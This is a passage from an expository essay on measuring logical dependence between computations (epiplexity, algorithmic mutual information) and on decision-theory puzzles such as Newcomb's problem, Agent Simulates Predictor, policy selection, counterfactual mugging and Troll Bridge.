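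Finzi and colleagues apply epiplexity to three claims that seem to follow from standard information theory but conflict with practice. One is that a deterministic calculation can't create information. They tested this claim on cellular automata, in which a fixed rule sets each cell of a row from its previous value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the result of 48 steps from a random row of 64 cells. Rule 15 gave a simple repeating pattern, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. Rule 30 gave results that the models could not predict at all, with maximal entropy and no epiplexity. Rule 54 gave a mixture of predictable and random behaviour, and had much more epiplexity than the other two.

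The order of the data can make a difference, contrary to another claim. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games, putting either the moves or the final board first. Putting the board first is much harder, because the model has to work out the moves from the board, whereas working out the board from the moves is straightforward. Given enough computing power, the models trained on the harder order had higher entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, both kinds of model solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained on the harder order were significantly better at judging which side was ahead.

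The last claim is that a model can learn no more structure than the process that generated its data contains. Finzi and colleagues trained models on rule 54 with increasing computing power. Epiplexity rose at first, probably because the models learned the moving shapes that the rule produces and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, a model that wrote out the intermediate rows did better, and epiplexity fell abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think this model had learned to apply the short rule step by step. More computing power therefore removed the need for structure that weaker models had relied on. This is a gradual version of what happens to logical information when P can compute Y.

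They expect such reversals to be uncommon in natural data. Using models of up to 160 million parameters, they estimated that web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then small images, and that over 99% of the information in the images was random.

To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues usually start from the area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the area is a million bits. They call this method crude, and also use a more rigorous one that is typically 2 to 10 times slower. The two estimates can differ several-fold, though they usually correlate well. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that training a model directly on epiplexity would require a signal that takes little compute to get for each batch, which neither method provides.

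### Does epiplexity measure dependence?

Finzi and colleagues also define conditional epiplexity, S_T(Y|X), as the length of the best program for predicting Y from X. It measures how complicated the connection between X and Y is, not how strong it is. Suppose X is a million coin tosses. If Y is an exact copy, the best program repeats X, but if Y is a million new tosses, the best program doesn't use X and gives each toss a probability of one half. Both programs are very short, so conditional epiplexity hardly distinguishes a copy from something unrelated. Conditional entropy does distinguish them, because it is zero for the copy and a million bits for the new tosses. To detect dependence, we would have to use the part of the theory that measures randomness, and that part resembles usable information.

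Finzi and colleagues' measure handles fixed outputs better than usable information does because it counts the length of the program, so storing a million-bit answer adds about a million bits. Usable information doesn't count the length of a stored answer.

Full knowledge remains a problem. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers a learner that has to discover patterns in simulated market prices. If the learner is given the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices, conditional on that code, can collapse. It may not collapse if the learner has no time to run the code.

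*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes Finzi and colleagues' "epiplexity" from a second quantity of the same name, which is the mutual information between an agent's internal state and a variable that describes its environment. The second quantity needs no limit on computing, but it is zero when the environment can be only one way, as it is for two programs without inputs.

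### Algorithmic mutual information

Kolmogorov complexity applies to single strings, so it needs no class of cases. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the string x, and K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when it has x as an input. The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

which is the saving from describing them together. Apart from a small error term, it equals K(y) − K(y|x), the amount by which x shortens the description of y.

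This works well for long, complicated strings, but a program's output can't be more complicated than the program. The first billion digits of pi have a description of perhaps a few hundred bits, so they can share at most that many with anything else. If X and Y each print 0 or 1, they share at most a few bits. Changing the programming language can alter K by more than that, so the measure can't distinguish a real connection from an effect of the choice of language. There is also no general way to calculate K. Finzi and colleagues cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that any formal system has a limit above which it can't prove the complexity of any particular string, and say that this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits.

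The definition also gives programs unlimited time, which amounts to assuming an omniscient observer. Once we have Y's code, "run this program" completely describes its output, and knowing X can't make that description noticeably shorter.

We could compare the programs' source code instead. Suppose X's code is 8,000 bits long and impossible to compress, and Y's code consists of X's code and another 2,000 bits of the same kind. The two then share about 8,000 bits, regardless of what they print or what anyone knows about them. But this measures shared text, so two programs that contain the same large library share a great deal even if neither uses it. Sorting programs written independently may share very little, although they always give the same results.

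Setting a time limit seems more promising. Let Kᵗ(y) be the length of the shortest program that prints y within t steps. In the squaring puzzle, suppose Y prints its whole final result, a 2,048-bit number, and every program is given n and a. With a budget of a million steps, "start from a and square a million times" is a short description of the result. With 700,000 steps, that program can't finish, but "start from x and square 400,000 more times" can. X's output therefore shortens the description at about the same budgets at which it informs a predictor.

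The saving is less than 2,048 bits, because a program could store one of the secret factors of n, which takes about 1,024 bits, and use Alice's shortcut. This program counts even if only Alice knows the factor, because the limit applies to running a program, not to finding it. Finzi and colleagues make a similar criticism of usable information, which limits the time for making a forecast but not for finding the rule used to make it.

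The time limit doesn't help in the original puzzle, where Y printed a single bit. A program that just prints "1" is shorter than any program that reads x and computes something from it, so the measure is zero at every time limit, even though X moves a predictor from 50% to certainty.

A time limit also makes the two formulas for mutual information give different results. Split the million bits from the secure generator into two halves, x and y. Describing either half takes about 256 bits, because a program can store the seed and run the generator. Describing both also takes about 256 bits, because they share that seed, so Kᵗ(x) + Kᵗ(y) − Kᵗ(x, y) is about 256. But x is of no use for predicting y, because nobody can recover the seed from it in the time available. Describing y therefore takes almost as many bits with x as without it, and Kᵗ(y) − Kᵗ(y|x) is close to zero.

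Finzi and colleagues found another difficulty in defining the structure of a single string. An older measure, sophistication, divides the string's shortest description into a program, which represents the structure, and the program's input. If we simply add a time limit, the same small program works for every string. It runs its input as another program for the permitted time and prints the result. The structural part is therefore equally small for all strings, so epiplexity needs a distribution of possible data.

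### Changing a value while a program runs

We can test directly whether Y uses X by running Y until it has calculated X's value, replacing that value with another, letting the program continue, and seeing whether its output changes. Somebody who already knows every output can still run this test. It also works for a single program without inputs.

The test also avoids counterlogicals. If X's value is 4, replacing the 4 in memory with a 5 doesn't contradict arithmetic, and the rest of the run determines exactly what happens next.

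The earlier program Y uses X's digit to calculate M, and prints 1 if M and N are both 1. X is 4, W is 0 and M is 1. Suppose N is also 1. Replacing the 4 with a 5 changes M to 0, so Y changes from 1 to 0. Storing M in the knowledge base hid this dependence from a predictor, but it doesn't affect the result of this replacement.

The choice of replacement matters, since replacing the 4 with a 6 would change nothing. If N were 0, no replacement would change Y, and we would have to alter N as well to discover the connection. In the squaring puzzle, replacing X's result x with n − x never changes the final result, because the two numbers have the same square modulo n. Some replacements are values the program could never have reached. If Y uses the digit to choose an entry from a list of ten, storing a 57 may crash the program, and we would learn little from the crash about how Y normally works.

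A more serious objection is that the result depends on how somebody wrote Y. A version that contains the factors of n can use Alice's shortcut and never calculate the value after 600,000 squarings. It prints the same output as the original but contains no value of X to replace. Another version might calculate X three times and use whichever value appears at least twice. Changing any one of the three then has no effect, although Y depends on X as much as before. To change all three together, we would first have to recognise that they are the same computation, which may be hard if their code looks different.

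The method also fails when X and Y are separate programs. If two calculators both work out 7 × 8, changing a number inside one has no effect on the other, so the method scores their dependence as zero, even though you could predict one display from the other. Benson-Tilsen's two models of the same chair are separate programs of this kind.

### Running both programs on many inputs

If X and Y accept inputs, we can run them on the same inputs and check whether their outputs vary together. The only uncertainty is about which input somebody will choose, so the method still works for an observer who knows the output on every input. It ignores how the code is written, so two programs that compute the same function get the highest possible score for those inputs, even if they share no lines.

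The range of inputs can determine the answer. Let X print 1 if its input is even, and let Y print 1 if its input is divisible by 6.

| Inputs from 1 to 600 | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|
| All | 0.19 |
| Odd numbers only | 0 |
| Multiples of 3 only | 1 |

On odd numbers both programs always print 0, so neither output varies. On multiples of 3 they always agree, so each output determines the other. All three figures are correct, but they describe different classes of cases.

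A program without inputs has no range of inputs to choose from, but we could treat one of its constants as an input. For a digit of pi we could vary the position, and for the squaring puzzle we could vary a, n or the number of squarings. If we vary a and keep n fixed at a suitable value, the whole results all determine one another, so every pair gets the same score, as the frames of the deterministic videos did. To distinguish the pairs, we would need to restrict the observer again.

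This method also doesn't distinguish learning about a computation from learning about its input. Suppose X just prints its input and Y performs a long calculation on the same input. Across many inputs, X's output completely determines Y's, so X gets the highest possible score. But for any one input, knowing X's output doesn't help us work out Y's, because we already have Y's code and input and still have to do the long calculation.

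To correct for this, we could also show the forecaster the input and measure how much X's output adds. An unlimited forecaster would still gain nothing. A limited one would gain something only if X had done a computation that the forecaster could not do itself. Optimal polynomial-time estimators allow this comparison for a class of questions. X would no longer get credit for merely printing the input, but the measure would require both a limited forecaster and a class of cases.

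The table compares all of these measures with logical information. The right-hand column lists what somebody has to choose before using each one.

| Measure | Does it survive full knowledge of the answer? | Does it apply to one fixed pair of computations? | What somebody must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical information | No | Yes, at a suitable budget | Predictor, budget and knowledge base |
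| Usable information | No, if the forecaster can work out the case in front of it | No, it is always zero | Forecasting rules and class of cases |
| Epiplexity | No, if the learner has the generating code and time to run it | No, and it measures structure rather than dependence | Time limit and class of cases |
| Algorithmic mutual information of outputs | No, Y's code already describes its output | In principle, but the amounts are usually too small to measure | Programming language |
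| The same, with a time limit | No, once there is time to run Y | Only if the outputs are long | Programming language and time limit |
| Algorithmic mutual information of source codes | Yes | Yes, but it measures shared text | Programming language |
| Changing a value during a run | Yes | Only if Y's run contains X's value | Place in the run and replacement values |
| Comparing outputs over many inputs | Yes | No | Range of inputs |

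## What goes wrong when a decision-maker knows too much about its predictor?

Suppose somebody forecasts what an agent will do and rewards the agent according to the forecast. If the agent has already worked out the forecast, its own choice gives it no further information about the forecast. The score is then zero, and the agent may choose badly as a result. The calculations below are original except where an author is credited.

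### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
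| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. Causal decision theory counts only what an action can bring about, so it recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory conditions on the action instead, so it recommends taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. At 99% accuracy, agents who take one box average $990,000 and agents who take both average $11,000. At 60% accuracy, the averages are $600,000 and $401,000.

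The evidential calculation depends on the agent being unsure what the predictor did. If the agent considers both choices equally likely and the predictor is 99% accurate, learning its own choice would give the agent about 0.92 bits of information about the prediction.

### An agent that runs the predictor

In a variant called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's program. In the original version, which Abram Demski describes in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), the agent has more processing power than the predictor, but the predictor reasons from stronger axioms. The predictor can therefore prove what the agent will do, and the agent can simulate the predictor to find out what it concluded.

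Suppose the agent runs the predictor before choosing. If it finds that the box is full, it can get $1,001,000 from both boxes or $1,000,000 from one, so it takes both. If it finds that the box is empty, it can get $1,000 from both or nothing from one, so it again takes both. The predictor can work this out from the agent's code, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. Another agent follows the same rule but has no time to run the predictor. It compares an expected $990,000 from one box with an expected $11,000 from both, and takes one. The predictor foresees this and fills the box, so the second agent gets $1,000,000, which is $999,000 more than the first agent got by knowing more.

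Free information can't normally lower an agent's expected payoff, because the agent can ignore it and choose as before. Here the predictor responds to what the agent would do with the information, so having it can lower the payoff. The agent's forecast about the box is perfectly accurate, but once the agent is certain that the box is empty, supposing that it takes one box no longer changes that forecast, and the 0.92 bits fall to zero.

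Thinking for less time can help an agent. A comment on Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (2017) considers a predictor that looks for a proof that the agent will take one box, and fills the box if it finds one. The predictor uses Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent, while the agent uses Peano arithmetic alone. An agent that stops well before the predictor can still see that, if it takes one box, the predictor can find a short proof that it does, so it takes one box and gets the million.

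But always stopping that early would make decisions that need more thought worse. To choose its own stopping point, the agent would have to show that its choice was still simple enough for the predictor to prove and that the predictor's reasoning was reliable. The commenter thinks the agent is very unlikely to reach a moment when it can show both. Logical inductors are more promising, since they can learn from experience to trust a stronger system's results to some extent.

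### Why trying out each action does not help

An agent that uses an inductor also has to estimate the results of actions it won't take. Scott Garrabrant shows why this is difficult in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) with an agent that can take either $5 or $10. A trader with most of the market's money bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly, and the bet counts only if the agent takes the $10. The agent relies on the resulting price and takes the $5. This voids the bet, so the trader can make it again next time.

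The usual fix is exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each action at random and so learns that taking the $10 yields $10. However, exploration only shows what happens when an action is unexpected. Suppose the agent also receives $100 multiplied by the probability that a predictor gives to its taking the $5. An agent that almost always takes the $5 earns about $105 each time. When it explores by taking the $10, it earns about $110, because the predictor still gave a high probability to the $5. So it learns to take the $10, the predictor's probability for the $5 drops to near zero, and the agent's earnings fall to about $10. Exploring the $5 now earns only about $5, so the agent never learns to go back to taking it.

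In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski suggests letting the predictor predict the exploration. But if the agent can predict it too, the agent already knows which action it will take, and its estimates for the other actions become unreliable again. Demski therefore uses a less developed state of the inductor to make the decision. The predictor has run for longer, so it can predict a random-looking choice that the earlier state cannot.

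### Letting an early state choose the policy

About five weeks later, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski turned this into a general method. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its prices to choose a policy, which is a program that takes a later state of the inductor and returns an action. Then the agent runs the inductor for much longer and takes the action the policy returns.

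Suppose an agent chooses its policy on day 1,000 of the market and can continue to day 1,000,000, while its predictor stops on day 10,000. On day 1,000, the inductor hasn't worked out what the predictor will conclude. It may have learned from similar problems that predictors of this kind usually foresee the policy. If so, it might give the box a 99% chance of being full under "take one box" and a 1% chance under "find out what is in the box, then take both". The agent therefore chooses "take one box". By day 10,000, the predictor has repeated the calculation, found the policy and filled the box. On day 1,000,000, the agent knows that the box is full and that taking both would gain another $1,000, but its policy is to take one, so it gets $1,000,000.

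The best policy depends on how the predictor uses its forecast. If it fills the box whenever it predicts one-boxing with at least 95% probability, the agent does best to take one box just over 95% of the time, which earns about $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to that probability, taking one box only 95% of the time would earn about $950,050, so the agent should always take one box.

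The method also handles a problem called counterfactual mugging. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give a version in which Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands on heads, paying just loses $10. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends whatever the agent would have wanted to commit to before the toss, which in this case is paying.

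We can replace the coin with the parity of a distant digit of pi. Omega asks for $10 if the digit is even, and pays $100 if it is odd and the agent would have paid had it been even. Suppose the agent calculates the digit and finds that it is even. It then knows that there is no consistent world in which it would have received the $100. An agent that uses policy selection still pays, as long as its early state is too weak to calculate the digit. That state assigns each parity a probability of about one half, so the expected value of a policy of paying is still about $45.

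The early state must sometimes be ignorant of much more than a digit. Demski imagines a creator who wants flowers and runs an agent only if its code shows that it will plant some. Planting makes the agent worse off, but never existing would be worse still. Policy selection chooses to plant if the early state doesn't know whether the agent exists. But if somebody gives the inductor axioms about the agent, or data from the agent's sensors, the inductor may infer too soon that the agent exists, and then planting seems only to make the agent worse off.

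### How early should the early state be?

Demski calls policy selection "a dirty trick", though he knew of no other that solved as many problems at once. The state that chooses the policy must be late enough to have sensible beliefs about the problem but early enough not to know the critical fact. He offers no principle for finding such a state, only results about what happens in the long run.

In the squaring puzzle, we could work out that X was informative from 400,000 to 1,000,000 steps because we knew how many steps each calculation took. Nobody has comparable figures for when an inductor's beliefs about a decision problem become sensible. An inductor's early prices are also largely arbitrary, so one inductor might have sensible beliefs by day 1,000 while another might still give absurd estimates long after it had calculated the prediction.

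Using an earlier state lets the method handle easier digits, but the agent then takes longer to reach reasonable policies. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that pays up on easier digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously. For instance, if the third digit of pi is still uncertain in the early state, many other things that matter to the decision may be uncertain too.

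The early state also compares policies using rough estimates, so the policy with the highest estimate is often overrated. If a thousand policies are all worth $50 and the estimates are wrong by up to $30 either way, the highest estimate will probably be almost $80. Demski proposes adding new policies slowly enough that an efficient trader can identify the leading group and profit by betting that the whole group is overpriced. He thinks some rate of growth would work, but he did not derive it.

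Someone could add more stages, with a very early state choosing how a slightly later one will choose the policy. According to a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the trade-off remains, because each earlier stage protects against learning the wrong fact but also gives an ignorant state more power to make silly decisions. The commenter doesn't expect a general solution, because an agent would have to have thought about the facts already to know exactly which ones to ignore, unless it happened to start with the right beliefs. This seems right for a method meant to work in every environment, but a rule of thumb might still do well in the environments agents actually meet.

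### Troll Bridge

Policy selection fails on some problems whichever early state the agent uses. In Troll Bridge, an agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows it up if the agent crosses only because it is exploring. An agent that crosses on purpose is safe.

Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up", and suppose that the agent can prove C. It then expects crossing to end badly, so it crosses only when exploring, and then the troll blows up the bridge. C is therefore true. The agent can follow this argument too, so it can prove that if C is provable, then C is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So the agent proves C and refuses to cross except when exploring, and each time it explores by crossing, the bridge blows up, consistent with C.

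The agent would reach this conclusion even if it began by expecting a safe crossing. Choosing the policy at an earlier stage only delays this, because the early state also develops from one problem to the next and eventually finds the proof. To avoid the conclusion, the agent would have to stay ignorant of a general argument about itself forever, whereas in Agent Simulates Predictor it needed to be ignorant of a particular prediction only until it had chosen.

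Demski, who credits the ideas mainly to Sam Eisenstat, was fairly sure of this result but had not checked the proof in detail. One commenter doubted it and suggested examining a market where a trader that favours crossing starts with 90% of the money. Demski replied that this trader would be ruined at once in an inductor whose prices jump to certainty as soon as a proof appears. He agreed that somebody should check whether the argument also works for inductors that respond to proofs more gradually.

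### A bit that the predictor does not know

In the problems so far, the agent could have done well by knowing less. Garrabrant describes a problem where the agent should use what it knows to choose its action, but should choose as though it might have learned something else. The predictor is far more powerful than the agent, but only the agent knows the value of a certain bit, b. The agent takes either $5 or $10. If b is 1, it also gets a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor expects that it would take the $5 if b were 0. Suppose each value of b is equally likely.

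| Policy | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take $5 if b = 0 and $10 if b = 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

The last policy is the best, but an agent that acts on its current knowledge won't follow it. If b is 0, no reward is available, so the agent takes the $10. If b is 1, the agent can't affect what it would have done if b had been 0, so it takes the $10 too. Exploration doesn't help, even though this predictor can foresee it, because no single trial includes both values of b.

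Garrabrant admits the problem looks contrived, but he thinks similar situations come up all the time. Someone who has no secret may refuse to answer a question, even though this does them some social harm, so that refusing doesn't reveal anything when they do have one. In poker, if a player bets only with strong cards, opponents soon stop calling.

Before learning b, the agent would want to commit to taking the $5 if b is 0. An ordinary Bayesian agent could get the same result without a commitment by returning to its prior, which gives each value of b a probability of one half, and choosing a policy from there. A logical inductor has no such prior, because its current prices also reflect its traders' calculations, and nobody can remove their effect.

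### Can we construct a prior for it?

Universal inductors, the variant that makes no explicit reference to logic, seemed to offer a solution. Their prices form a probability distribution at every stage, and one can condition on axioms as if they were observations. In one attempt to use them, the agent used this distribution to choose a policy, and a separate program then supplied the logical facts the policy required.

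The attempt failed because a universal inductor is uncertain about which theory is true, not about what a computation will output. In Benson-Tilsen's example, an inductor that has run long enough already favours the true value of a distant digit of pi, because a sequence that follows pi forever has a much shorter description than one that departs from it later.

Suppose the agent gives the true parity a probability of 99.9% in the digit version of counterfactual mugging. If the digit is odd, the agent is nearly sure that nobody will ask it to pay. A policy of paying when asked then has an expected value of $99.89, so the agent adopts it. If the digit is even, the agent is nearly sure that it will be asked, and it refuses because the same policy has an expected value of −$9.89.

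The agent never has to pay and might collect $100, depending on how Omega decides, when the digit is odd, what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. Omega could search the inductor for calculations of the digit and alter their results. If it finds them all, the altered inductor believes that the digit is even and refuses to pay, so Omega pays nothing. If the wealthiest traders calculate the digit in a disguised way that Omega misses, the altered inductor still believes that the digit is odd, agrees to pay, and earns the $100. The payoff then depends on how those traders' programs are written, just as changing a value during a run gave different results for programs that did the same job in different ways.

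We can restate the problem so that Omega never has to simulate an impossible world, which answers the objection that the problem is unfair. Suppose nobody can calculate the digit today, but everybody will be able to tomorrow. Today, Omega forecasts how likely the agent is to pay if the digit turns out to be even. If the digit turns out to be odd, Omega gives the agent $100 with that probability. The expected gain is $45 for an agent that Omega is sure will pay and zero for one that it is sure will refuse. In this version, Omega only has to make a conditional forecast before it knows the digit.

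A saved early state of an inductor is also difficult to consult, because it has assigned probabilities to only finitely many sentences and an agent may later need to ask about others. Computing an answer then takes time, and longer questions take more time just to read. UDT1.01, a proposed algorithm for updateless choice, has this problem. If we give the early state more time for longer questions, it may be able to do the calculations we wanted to keep from it.

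A small allowance does little harm. The number one trillion has only 13 digits, so one step per digit wouldn't let the early state calculate the trillionth digit of pi. But a questioner could write the same number as a trillion strokes, and the early state would then get a trillion steps. The predictor with a growing knowledge base had the same problem because irrelevant entries gave it enough time to compute Y. One proposed repair also limits which prices can affect each other, so that a sentence's price depends only on sentences of the same length or shorter. The early state can then answer a question after finding finitely many prices. This makes its beliefs easier to consult, but doesn't settle how much computation it should do.

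### Should an agent act as if it had not done the calculation?

The main argument for paying Omega is reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable if it wouldn't want to replace its own way of making decisions. An agent that refuses to pay isn't stable, because before calculating the digit it would prefer to become one that pays. Garrabrant considers such instability a bad sign for any decision theory, and an especially bad one for anyone who hopes to understand what the agent will eventually do.

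Stability in this sense requires more than keeping to one's plans. A comment on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) points out that an agent can plan around its own future refusals. If it expects to refuse to pay Omega, it doesn't plan to pay, so it never breaks a plan. Another commenter replies that if this agent could rewrite itself before the coin toss, it would still choose to become an agent that pays.

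Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, defends updatelessness in the same discussion, arguing that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information. On his view, learning just means responding to news as one's past self would have wanted. The agent can calculate as many digits of pi as it likes, because it won't use the results to act against what it would have wanted earlier.

Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn, but objects that it has to use its early beliefs, which may be bad, to decide which of its actions should depend on what it learns. No rule for making this decision works regardless of what those beliefs are. Letting an action depend on new information helps the agent respond well, but it can also let others exploit the response.

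Committing too early can go wrong in the game of Chicken, where two agents can each insist or yield. Suppose an agent that insists gains $5 if the other yields, an agent that yields to an insistent one gets nothing, and both lose $10 if both insist. An agent that waits to see what the other does can expect the other to insist, so it yields and gets nothing. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will yield, committing immediately to insisting is worth 0.8 × $5 − 0.2 × $10 = $2. But if both agents start with this belief, both commit and both lose $10. Each made the best choice given its early beliefs, but a little more thought about the other might have prevented the loss.

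Greater intelligence may not remove the risk. Soto compares reaching agreement to beating a copy of oneself at Go, which doesn't get easier as one improves. More capable agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to gain at each other's expense. He concludes that updatelessness is exactly what an agent needs to maximise expected value according to its prior, but he doubts that this is a good account of rational choice in complicated environments.

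As a compromise, one commenter proposes that agents ignore observations when choosing a policy but always use the results of their own calculations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It refuses to pay when the coin flip is replaced by a digit it has calculated, but the commenter thinks such cases are rare, and that an agent expecting one could make a binding commitment first. Soto answers that philosophers since W. V. Quine have doubted that a sharp line exists between what we observe and what we calculate. He also thinks that bargaining often has the same structure as the digit problem, so the cases may not be rare. Even if everyone agreed on where to draw the line, some agents might gain by exploiting those who respected it. And an agent would have to make its binding commitment before thinking much, which brings back the problem of bad early beliefs.

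The compromise would also leave the agent in Agent Simulates Predictor with $1,000, because that agent learns the prediction by calculating it. Whether this is acceptable depends on how often agents meet predictors they can simulate.

### What would an updateless agent count as an observation?

Demski and colleagues still regarded the problem as unsolved in 2025. *Understanding Trust* studies when an agent has no wish to modify itself, and proves simple results for updateless agents with ordinary probabilistic beliefs. The proof for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once is only a few lines long. If payoffs depend only on the agent's behaviour, then for any policy that involves rewriting its own code, an equally valuable policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

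The result doesn't carry over to an agent that is still working out the consequences of what it knows. Demski and colleagues call such an agent's prior "terrible". They want a bad prior to do little damage if the agent gets better information later, and they illustrate this with a biased coin. Omega chooses the coin's bias uniformly at random and shows the agent some demonstration tosses before the toss that counts.

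In one version, if the coin lands on tails, Omega asks what the agent would have done on heads after seeing the same demonstration. The agent should then use the evidence, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After nine heads in nine demonstration tosses, the probability of another head is 10/11, so paying and refusing are equally good. After ten heads in ten tosses, it is 11/12, and the agent should refuse. In another version, Omega averages over all the demonstrations the agent might have seen. The agent should then pay regardless of what it saw, because agreeing to pay after a given demonstration costs at most $10 and gains $50, with both amounts weighted by the probability of seeing that demonstration.

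The updateless agent thus uses a piece of information exactly when Omega's reasoning takes that information as given. If an agent could treat its calculations the same way, it would use everything it had worked out except where it saw an advantage in not doing so. This is an attractive answer to Soto's complaint about bad early beliefs, but the agent still has to rely on its prior to judge where the advantage lies.

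It is also unclear what should count as an observation. A coin toss has a definite list of possible results, but thinking for longer changes an agent's beliefs in ways that no such list describes. Demski and colleagues suggest using the agent's complete set of beliefs as the observation. These beliefs are market prices, and a sentence describing all the prices in a later market is much longer than any the early market has priced. They therefore discuss an unpublished construction by Eisenstat that extends the early beliefs to these long sentences and treats later price changes as ordinary conditioning. They conjecture, but have not proved, that this construction and a few further conditions would yield an updateless agent that doesn't want to modify itself.

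The 2026 essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating updatelessness as a single general promise to do whatever it would have been good to promise in advance. This avoids having to say that paying Omega is rational after the coin has landed. The essay argues that rival proposals, in which an agent uses its current beliefs to choose good dispositions, fail when the coin is deterministic, because the other result was never possible. But the proposal doesn't specify which earlier self should have made the promise. An agent's beliefs favour paying before it calculates the digit but not a moment later, so Demski's question about the early state remains.

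A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* would treat a calculation as one more experience that might mislead. An agent that seems to have found an even digit could then be mistaken, or could be part of Omega's simulation of a case that never arises. Neither possibility requires imagining that arithmetic is different. But if the agent trusts its calculation to the usual degree, paying $10 for a chance at $100 looks worthwhile only if it sees more than a one in eleven chance that the digit is really odd, and few careful calculations leave that much doubt.

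A reply quotes a 2023 report by Soto on what such a simulation would involve. To test an agent's response to a coin, Omega can show it a different result and leave the rest of the agent alone. But an agent told a false digit might calculate the true one and realise that it is in a simulation. Omega would have to falsify the calculation too, and Soto knows of no principled way to identify which part of the agent's thinking is that calculation. The commenter answers that some part of it obviously is. That may be true of a short program written to calculate the digit, but it is much less obvious in a large market where many traders calculate it in different ways.

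### Which level of knowledge is the right one?

Demski doubts this question has an answer. Someone outside a decision problem can put different agents into it and compare what they earn. An agent inside the problem can't, because it faces only the situation as it is. It can recover something like the outside view by going back to an early state and asking what would follow from each policy, but different early states give different results. For example, the contents of the box depend on the agent's policy on day 1,000 but not on day 1,000,000. Demski thinks that some of these states have most of the properties we would want, but that nothing marks any of them as the correct one.

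The biased-coin example is a partial guide. It suggests that the agent should take as given whatever its predictor takes as given. In Agent Simulates Predictor, this means choosing from a state in which the agent hasn't yet worked out the prediction. An agent that faces several predictors of different strengths would then need a different starting state for each. The contents of one box could depend on its choice while the contents of another, filled by a weaker predictor, did not.
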